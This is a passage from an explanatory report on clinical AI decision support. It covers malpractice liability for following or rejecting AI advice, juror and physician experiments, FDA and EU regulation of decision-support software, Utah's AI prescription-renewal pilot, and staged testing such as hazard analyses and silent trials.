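| Non-standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Non-standard care | Injury | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Rejects it | Standard care | Good | No |

The physician is liable in only two cases, and in both a non-standard treatment injured the patient. The AI's advice does not affect liability. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the conclusion that the safest legal use of medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool". A physician can reject a correct but unusual recommendation from the software without legal risk, even if the patient is harmed as a result.

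Price and colleagues expected the law to change as AI became normal practice. According to HealthExec, they predicted that physicians would be able to defend a non-standard treatment by citing the AI's advice (the seventh case in the table) well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting such advice (the sixth case).

As of 2024, no US court had directly ruled on how AI advice affects the standard of care. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups with 18 US and European surgeons, who didn't regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

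*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*, a case study from Shenzhen, describes one hospital's policy that holds clinicians liable for any harm that results from overriding a correct AI recommendation.

The Shenzhen study adds that developers answer for proven design flaws, and that a joint review decides cases where both the AI and the clinician were wrong. This is hospital policy, not a court ruling, but it reverses the sixth case in the table.

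### How jurors and the public assign blame

Because there are so few court cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher score suggests a lower risk of liability.

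*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new US participants and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on experts they appoint themselves. The table groups the average ratings by the treatment the patient received.

| Treatment given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
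|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

US participants took both the standard of care and the AI's advice into account. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, participants in 2020 rated accepting the advice as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it. In the later samples, the two ratings were statistically equivalent. These results contradict the prediction that following non-standard advice is the greater legal risk.

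However, the AI's influence was much weaker in the later US sample. For the same treatment, the AI's agreement raised the physician's rating by about 1.2 points in 2020 but only 0.4 points in 2023. The two samples came from different survey panels, so attitudes may not have changed that much. Participants also heard no expert witnesses and didn't deliberate, and most real malpractice claims settle before a jury decides them.

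In a 2026 experiment described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed although AI had correctly flagged the scan. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

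The second reading did not help this patient, but jurors seem to have taken it as a sign of care. It also matches the practice of deciding before seeing the advice, so the same step may reduce both legal risk and risk to patients. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether the second reading would protect a radiologist from liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

The public may also blame the hospital. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes a 2026 vignette study by Choi, Kim and colleagues. Participants held a hospital more responsible for an adverse event, and were more likely to consider legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. They reacted less strongly when the physician combined the AI's input with an independent assessment than when the physician only oversaw the AI.

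The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is reasonable if the description is true. But a hospital could also reduce complaints without making patients any safer by describing a rushed approval as collaboration.

### Defensive following and defensive ignoring

These rules and attitudes can push physicians away from the choice that is best for the patient. Suppose a physician thinks there is a probability p that the advice is right. Let R be the blame for rejecting right advice and A the blame for accepting wrong advice. A physician who cared only about avoiding blame would follow the advice if

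p > A / (A + R)

If wrongly accepting advice and wrongly rejecting it attract equal blame, the threshold is 50%, which is also best for the patient if both mistakes do equal harm. In the analysis by Price and colleagues, rejecting non-standard advice carries no liability, so the threshold is 100% and the physician would ignore even advice that is almost certainly right. If jurors blamed wrongful rejection twice as much as wrongful acceptance, the threshold would fall to 33%, and the physician would follow some advice that they think is probably wrong.

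Real physicians also care about their patients, so their incentive to agree with the AI is weaker than this. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement will count against them, and that patients suffer anxiety and extra tests as a result. The juror studies measure blame but not how physicians respond to it, so how much it changes their decisions remains unknown.

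### The physician as a liability sink

Lawton and colleagues fear that clinicians will become "liability sinks", held liable for software errors they have little control over. They compare the physician to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system handed back control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to avoid the crash. Under British law, the driver would probably still be liable.

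Their argument depends on who is easiest to sue. In England and Wales, a patient can bring an ordinary negligence claim against the physician. A claim against the developer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is harder, because the patient has to identify and prove a defect in the software. The Act doesn't appear to cover software supplied without hardware, and courts applying it assess a product as it was when supplied, so later updates don't count. The hospital normally pays for an employed physician's negligence, but only after the patient has established that the physician was at fault. The physician can try to recover a share from the developer, but the developer's contract may rule this out.

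Employed physicians, then, take more of the blame than of the financial cost. The blame still harms them, as clinicians involved in a patient's injury can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and some have killed themselves. But many hospital physicians in the United States are independent contractors rather than employees, so the hospital isn't automatically liable for their negligence.

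The clinical side may not always bear the liability. *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* reviewed 17 Chinese disputes over AI that diagnoses children and judged that liability had fallen on the wrong party in 11. These included cases where hospitals were held liable for faults in the algorithm and cases where developers were held liable for mistakes in its use. The figures are questionable because the review counts 12 disputes over misdiagnosis but assigns causes of misdiagnosis to all 17.

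A 2025 brief in JAMA Health Forum, by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin, focuses on the strain on physicians. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) summarises its argument that physicians have to know when to trust software that even its creators can't fully explain, and answer for the result whether they trusted it too much or too little. The researchers warn that this could increase burnout and medical errors, which AI was supposed to reduce. They recommend clearer laws, as well as training and feedback that help physicians learn when to trust the tool. Their prediction is plausible, but the brief doesn't measure the extra burden.

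### Does being answerable make people check more?

Hospitals might accept some unfairness to physicians if responsibility made physicians more careful. In the classic experiment on this question, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had volunteers perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who weren't accountable.

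That experiment shows that some accountability is better than none. Physicians already answer to patients, employers and licensing boards, so a more useful test is whether stressing their responsibility adds anything. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 Chinese physicians. Each diagnosed 10 written cases, saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasoning, and could then change their answer. The researchers told one group that the physician bore full responsibility and another that physician and AI shared it equally. They reminded physicians in a third group of responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's. The control group received none of these messages.

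| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference. They may have assumed it already, and an on-screen statement is a much weaker incentive than the threat of a lawsuit. The reminder at the moment of disagreement worked much better. Physicians in that group changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, but so did the equal-responsibility group, which scored worst. Greater willingness to change a diagnosis therefore can't explain the gain by itself.

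The experiment had only 24 physicians in each group, so the result needs to be replicated. It measured overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the reminder helped physicians reject wrong advice or use correct advice. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians might come to ignore the reminders, as they do other alerts. Still, the two experiments suggest that a hospital gains more by prompting physicians when a decision needs attention than by repeatedly telling them that the decision is theirs.

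### What developers and hospitals learn from harm

If physicians bear the cost of software errors, developers have less reason to prevent them. Product labels and contracts can strengthen this effect. Lawton and colleagues note that classing a system as clinical support makes it cheaper and quicker to bring to market. HLC's legal advice, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, suggests that companies could reduce their litigation risk by making clear in marketing and training that a tool is an adjunct to independent medical judgement, and that contracts may provide a useful defence.

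Such a disclaimer costs the developer almost nothing and doesn't improve the physician's check. The developer may then lose the least from a fault in the model, even though it is best placed to fix it. When hospitals buy a system, they can ask the vendor to cover losses caused by the system's errors. Individual physicians rarely have the bargaining power to do the same.

More liability for developers would also have drawbacks. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor quoted in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault When AI Fails in Health Care?*, points out that uncertainty about legal risk raises the cost of capital, which influences what products reach patients and at what price. Patients are also worse off when a useful tool never reaches the market. Because Mello's concern is uncertainty, it supports clear rules more strongly than it supports protecting developers.

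Blame also affects what hospitals learn from near misses, errors that someone catches before they harm a patient. A physician who almost followed a dangerous recommendation has useful information about the software, but reporting it may look like an admission of carelessness. A log of overrides would help hospitals find faults in the software, but a patient's lawyer could use it to show that a physician had rejected correct advice. Under a rule like the Shenzhen hospital's, physicians have even more reason to worry about such records.

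Investigators can also stop too early if they conclude that the physician should have noticed the error. The fault then stays in the software and could affect the next patient. Even a hospital that wants to learn from an incident may struggle if nobody can work out why the software went wrong. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to conclude instead that they should stop using the AI.

### The case for leaving responsibility with the physician

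Physicians should still be responsible, because someone has to decide and dividing responsibility can leave everyone waiting for someone else to check. In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians who shared responsibility equally with the AI made fewer correct diagnoses than those who were fully responsible (p = 0.047). Having one clear decision-maker also helps an injured patient, who would otherwise have to establish which of several companies caused the harm before claiming compensation.

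The physician can also have information that the software lacks, such as fluid losses missing from the record or a patient's fear of a treatment. Patients trust physicians partly because they believe the physician wishes them well, a belief that makes no sense about software. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue in *When Doctors and AI Interact* that only humans can be moral agents, because AI lacks autonomy and sentience, and they oppose fully automated systems in medicine.

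Professional bodies and governments have generally held the physician responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US physicians, said in 2024 guidance that physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and should be able to give their reasons for following or rejecting its advice. According to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, a 2018 notice from Japan's health ministry treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician. Guidance from England's NHS also requires a health professional to make the final decision.

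The US boards' request for reasons is sensible, because a physician who has to explain why they followed the advice can't simply click "accept". But the request only works if physicians have the time and information to form those reasons. The arguments for holding physicians responsible also don't justify holding them solely responsible. The physician can answer for the decision, the hospital for the workload and training, and the developer for defects in the software. Lawton and colleagues would also have the software predict the likely results of each treatment instead of recommending one. Physician and patient could then make a decision that they understood, and it would be fairer to hold the physician responsible for it.

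### The new EU rules on defective products

From 9 December 2026, a new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for patients in the European Union to claim against developers. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A developer can be liable for defects introduced after release by updates or other changes under its control. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

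*Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black Box AI Era* (2024) argued that product liability law should address these difficulties of proof and that the United States could learn from the European approach.

The directive also weakens the defence that the physician made the decision. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the developer remains liable to the patient and can't exclude that liability by contract. The physician may also be liable under national negligence law. But the patient still has to show that the software was defective, and one bad recommendation doesn't prove that. Developers can generally still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time.

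The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states have to pass by 9 December 2026. Patients can't normally rely on an EU directive against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, they would mostly have to use the existing national rules until the new law takes effect. The new rules cover only products placed on the market after that date, so claims over many systems already in use will remain under the old ones. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in claims involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

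## When is decision support regulated as a medical device?

A physician's ability to check the software's advice also affects whether a regulator examines the software. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, partly because a health professional can review the basis for its advice. Companies can sell such software without first showing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective.

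### The four US criteria

The agency explains how it applies the Act in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. It assesses each function of a product separately. A function falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
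2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives them recommendations. In the FDA's view, a specific diagnosis or treatment directive goes too far.
4. It is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

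The table applies these criteria to three kinds of software.

| Criterion | Sepsis dosing recommender | AI that finds abnormalities on scans | LLM that comments on a care plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Probably fails | Fails | Passes if it reads only notes and single test results |
| 2. Medical information | Probably fails | Fails | Passes on the same condition |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Fails if it names a specific dose | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis | Depends on how it words the advice |
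| 4. Independent review | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Can't change the result | Doubtful |
| Likely status | Device | Device | Unsettled |

A system like the AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device. The FDA counts hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen as a pattern, and intensive care units typically record vital signs at least that often. The guidance also lists sepsis alarm software as a device. By contrast, the FDA's examples of software that can escape regulation include a program that also advises on intravenous fluids, but uses a hospital patient's once-daily blood tests and recommends several options.

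Software that analyses a scan fails Criterion 1 even if a radiologist re-examines every image. If the software analyses only the radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a suggested diagnosis, the FDA may choose not to regulate it.

An LLM that comments on a care plan, as AI Consult does in Kenya, is the hardest to classify. It would meet Criterion 3 if it listed treatments to consider, but generally not if it told the physician to give a particular drug. For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends a plain-language explanation of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and enough information about the patient for the physician to judge the advice. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that LLMs fail this criterion. An LLM's explanation is another output rather than a record of how it reached its advice, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim.

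That argument is too strict if the physician needs only good grounds for the recommendation. A physician who opens the cited guideline and finds that it recommends the drug has reviewed a basis for the advice, even if the LLM arrived at it another way. But an LLM that comments on every care plan will also comment on plans made in emergencies, when the physician may not have time to open the guideline.

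### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance without first inviting public comment. It issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Congress wrote the four criteria, so the FDA could change only how it interprets and enforces them.

The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 guidance treated such software as a device because it didn't offer a list of options (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). Under the new guidance, software that recommends a specific treatment still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

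Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device, although Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes it as potentially "non-device". The FDA could start enforcing the rules again without any change in the law. The guidance also gives no method for deciding whether only one option is appropriate, so developers will presumably decide for themselves. A sepsis dosing recommender would have difficulty qualifying, because there is no gold standard to show that only one dose is right.

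The FDA is also more lenient towards some risk scores. It doesn't intend to regulate software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. This 24-hour example is the closest the guidance comes to defining a time-critical decision.

Law firms disagree about how much automation bias and time-critical use still affect whether software is a device. The 2022 guidance discussed both under Criterion 3. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) notes that the FDA removed them from that discussion and concludes that professionals can now use software in more ways without making it a device. Covington (2026) and Cooley say that the FDA has mostly moved its concerns about them to Criterion 4.

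The text of the guidance supports Covington and Cooley. Software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails Criterion 4, because the FDA considers the professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, though it sets no limit. It still warns about automation bias, which it says urgency makes worse. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid regulation as a device, so failing Criterion 4 is enough to make it one. The new leniency towards single recommendations doesn't help urgent advice either, because it applies only to software that meets Criterion 4.

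The FDA's drafting probably added to the confusion. According to the National Law Review, at least one passage in the 6 January text still indicated that time-critical software fails Criterion 3. The 29 January correction deleted a reference to time-critical decisions, but several of the FDA's examples still describe time-critical software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

### Less burden on useful tools, or reliance on a weak check?

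Covington argues that the 2022 approach was hard to apply because it seemed to require a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate. Such a list may not protect patients, since the radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

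In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) warn that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. They also argue that explainable output is not enough, because too little information could cause a physician to miss something, while too much could hide important details or lead to unnecessary tests. The experiments described earlier support their argument, since explanations did little to help physicians reject wrong advice.

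The FDA sensibly separates urgent from non-urgent decisions, but having time doesn't ensure a good review. Physicians in the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice had more than 12 minutes per case, and the errors still lowered their scores. Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. But newer experiments on physicians give the FDA more reason for this concern, and not only in emergencies.

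The rules for LLMs remain unclear. By September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted there, says most companies with generative tools are staying in areas that don't trigger device regulation.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that proposes judging generative AI by what it does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and by the consequences of a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the discussion paper doesn't settle which functions are devices. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored the product closely afterwards. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance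 on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

### The European Union's device rules and AI Act

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a physician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. Rule 11 assigns a risk class to software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

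| Worst harm that the decision could cause | Risk class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III (highest) |
| Serious deterioration or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

An independent organization called a notified body must assess the maker's quality system and technical documentation before a device in class IIa or higher goes on sale. A sepsis dosing recommender would be in class III on the wording of the rule, because a wrong dose can kill. Official guidance also considers how directly the software drives treatment, which might support class IIb. An LLM intended to advise on treatment would be at least class IIa, even if it only commented on a physician's plan.

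AI that is a medical device and needs a notified body's assessment is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when it informs or recommends human decisions. Another article requires hospitals that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

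These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final text moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The later date applies to medical devices, a year after the original deadline.

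Article 14 may also never fully apply to medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a new mechanism for limiting specific AI Act duties where product-specific rules provide equivalent protection. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

### What counts as proof that a physician can review the advice?

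In the United States, developers rely mainly on documents to show that their software falls outside device regulation. The Cures Act requires the developer to intend that professionals be able to review the software's advice, but it does not require that they succeed in doing so. Developers normally assess this themselves, without submitting anything to the FDA. FDA guidance recommends disclosing the software's inputs, how it was developed and the results of validation studies, and adds that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability.

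In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It meets the first three criteria and the decision isn't urgent, but it fails Criterion 4 because the physician can't see which information it used, how the developers separated the training and test data, or which factors influenced the recommendation. The developer could apparently fix all three problems by disclosing this information, without having to show that doing so helps physicians catch more errors.

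Hospitals may soon receive less of this information. A US rule finalized in 2023 requires makers of certified health record software to disclose 31 facts about each AI tool they supply, including its training data and external validation. A proposed rule, HTI-5, would remove this requirement, according to *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a Regulatory Review article by the founder of a company called Precoh. The government argues that the disclosures have not been shown to be clinically useful. The article responds that they were mainly for the hospital staff who choose and audit software, not for physicians treating patients. HTI-5 was not yet final in August 2026.

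Software regulated as a medical device gets outside review, but usually not a trial of how physicians use it. According to the same article, randomized trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared.

Article 14 comes closer to what matters for patients because it requires that people can oversee the system effectively. But it doesn't set a minimum rate at which they must catch errors, and neither it nor the US exemption explicitly requires developers to test how often physicians reject wrong advice. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak standard by itself, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

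### Utah's prescription renewals

A pilot in Utah is meant to remove the physician's approval for some prescriptions. Doctronic's chatbot can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The chatbot asks the patient about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and changes in health, then looks for warning signs and drug interactions (Medical Economics, 2026). If it finds no problem, it sends the order directly to a pharmacy. If it is uncertain or detects something unusual, it is supposed to pass the case to a clinician.

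Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, and the exemption for reviewable advice covers only software for professionals. Utah can relax its own rules for the pilot but can't waive federal device law. But Covington notes that the FDA has not directly addressed how it will regulate AI-generated prescription renewals.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment or renewing prescriptions for controlled or addictive drugs. Physicians must also review the AI's first 250 renewal decisions in each class of drug before it may act alone in that class. The pilot has still alarmed doctors, lawyers and public health experts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

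Without access to the patient's existing health record, the AI may depend on the patient to mention a recent hospital stay or a worrying blood test. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make the pilot conditional on that access. Goodman and Morgan warn that AI is much worse at admitting uncertainty than at answering medical questions, so it may fail to refer difficult cases to physicians once they no longer approve each renewal.

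The pilot had not reached that stage in the latest report, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the AI's work. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the AI would have approved six or seven renewals that a physician would not have. Some of these disagreements may have been harmless. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has started an independent review.

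The 250 reviews provide direct evidence about the AI's decisions, but they can't rule out rare errors. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 in a drug class, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

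## What steps should separate past records from routine use?

Neither US nor EU rules explicitly require developers to show how often physicians catch bad advice, so hospitals have to do much of the testing themselves. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* summarizes interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organizations that used other companies' AI, 92% said they evaluated it. But only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated environment for testing, and they disagreed about what "validation" means. Some meant checking that a workflow works, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and safety over time.

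A staged path brings a system closer to patients only after it has passed a test that could have exposed a danger.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis on past records | How often the software recommends treatments that experts already consider dangerous | Dangers that nobody listed |
| Silent trial | Missing data, technical faults and lower accuracy in current patients | How staff respond to the output |
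| Simulation | Whether physicians understand the advice and reject dangerous doses | How they behave on a busy ward |
| Small supervised live study | Practical problems and frequent harms | Rare harms and modest effects on outcomes |
| Randomized trial | Whether patients do better or worse on average | Very rare harms and the effects of later changes |
| Monitoring after launch | Faults that develop during use | Harms too rare or subtle to stand out |

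### Listing the dangers first

In a hazard analysis, clinicians and engineers list the ways a system could hurt a patient, then check how often it would do so. They can do this even for sepsis, where the exact right dose is unknown, because some doses are plainly dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards for the AI Clinician, covering too little and too much of each drug. They counted how often physicians had made these hazardous decisions at 984,269 points in the Boston intensive-care records.

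| Hazard | Times it could have occurred | How often physicians did it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| The highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid in the circulation | 661 | 53.8% |
| The highest fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% |

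Physicians made at least one of these decisions at 21,489 points, or 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079 points, about 7% fewer. It did better than physicians on three of the hazards. The difference in withholding fluid from patients who seemed to need it was not statistically significant.

The physicians probably had reasons for some of their decisions. They more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and the data included some dying patients despite the researchers' efforts to exclude them. Physicians may also keep blood pressure high on purpose after certain brain haemorrhages. The records rarely include such reasons, so the comparison may make the software look better than it is.

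The team then retrained the AI Clinician, subtracting 30 points from its reward for every hazardous decision in the training data. The new version chose a hazardous treatment 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the physicians but only about 6% fewer than the original software. A penalty discourages hazardous doses but doesn't rule them out. A fixed limit could block every dose on the list, though physicians would then need a way to override it for unusual patients. The researchers counted these decisions in the training records, so the improvement might be smaller in new patients.

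Festor and colleagues conclude that the extra safety reduced performance only slightly, because the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the physicians. These off-policy estimates are hard to believe. If the scale still ran from −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost all patients survived under the policy, and a value of 0 would mean that half of the physicians' patients died.

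A hazard analysis needs no new patients and can be enough to reject a system. Passing it means only that the software rarely makes the mistakes the analysis checks for. The researchers name other mistakes that a finished product would have to avoid, such as giving rapid fluid infusions to patients with heart failure.

### Running the system in silence

The next step is a silent trial. Researchers connect the software to the live hospital record, store each output with the time it appeared, and later compare it with what happened. *Evaluation and Monitoring* lists questions that a silent trial can answer, including how many alerts the model produces in real operations and how many are false when staff fill in records as usual.

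*The silent trial* (2022) describes how researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto trained a model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys with hydronephrosis would need surgery. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. It often resolves by itself, but some infants need surgery for an obstruction, and finding out which ones can involve years of scans and painful, invasive tests. On past images held out from training, the model had an AUC of 0.90 and caught 92% of the obstructed kidneys.

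From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on the scans of children attending the clinic, while doctors treated the children as usual without seeing its predictions. The AUC was 0.50. The model identified every obstructed kidney only because it classified all 523 kidney observations as obstructed. If doctors had relied on it, they might have ordered unnecessary invasive tests.

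The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the new images were PNG files, whereas the original ones were processed JPEGs. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. Saving the new images as JPEGs before feeding them to the model raised the AUC to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included.

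The team then retrained the model on both the old and new data and ran a second silent trial with 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91, and the model identified 97% of obstructed kidneys and correctly ruled out obstruction in 54% of the others. The second trial was essential because the team had used the first trial's data to repair the model, so those data were no longer an independent test.

Many silent trials are less informative. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. Most of the 75 reported AUCs and similar technical measures. Far fewer compared the AI's outputs with clinicians' findings for the same patients, and those comparisons varied greatly in thoroughness. The studies also included relatively little about how people would use the system.

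The review appeared in Nature Health in 2026. Its corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials focused on measures with no clinical use and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet, but an international project called CANAIRI is developing them. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

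Treatment recommenders need a different test from the one in Toronto. Surgeons there eventually found out which kidneys needed an operation, but a silent trial of the AI Clinician can't show what would have happened to a patient on a dose that nobody gave. Researchers can still count hazardous recommendations, missing inputs and delays, and ask doctors to rate the recommended doses.

However, doctors' agreement with the software is a poor criterion for approving it. In their London simulation study, Festor and colleagues point out that software meant to improve on current care will sometimes recommend treatment the clinical team would not have chosen. Software that always agreed with doctors would be useless, but a disagreement could mean either that the software is better than the doctors or that it is dangerous. Even after experts review the disagreements, some will remain unresolved until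 a trial compares patient outcomes.

### What do staff owe a patient whom the hidden system flags?

Suppose a sepsis model is running silently, meaning that doctors don't see its output. It gives a patient a very high risk score, and the patient dies two days later. The family might reasonably ask why nobody told the doctors.

Researchers usually withhold warnings during a silent trial because nobody yet knows whether the score is meaningful. In the first silent trial in Toronto, passing on every warning would have meant raising an alarm about every kidney. Even a fairly good model may produce six false alerts for each true one, and interrupting staff for all of them could delay care for other patients. Acting on the output would also mean the trial was no longer silent, so the hospital would lose its safe test.

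This answer is weaker when a qualified person reviews the case while the patient is still in danger. A doctor who checks the output and sees from the chart that a patient has untreated shock is no longer relying on an unproven score and should contact the treating team. The duty comes from what the doctor knows about the patient, regardless of why they looked at the chart.

A hospital can decide in advance how to handle such cases. Its protocol could list the findings that require a call, name someone to make it, and tell that person to report the facts in the chart without mentioning the model's score. The researchers could then analyse those patients separately, since the calls may have changed their outcomes. They should report how many calls they made, because frequent calls would mean the trial was no longer really silent.

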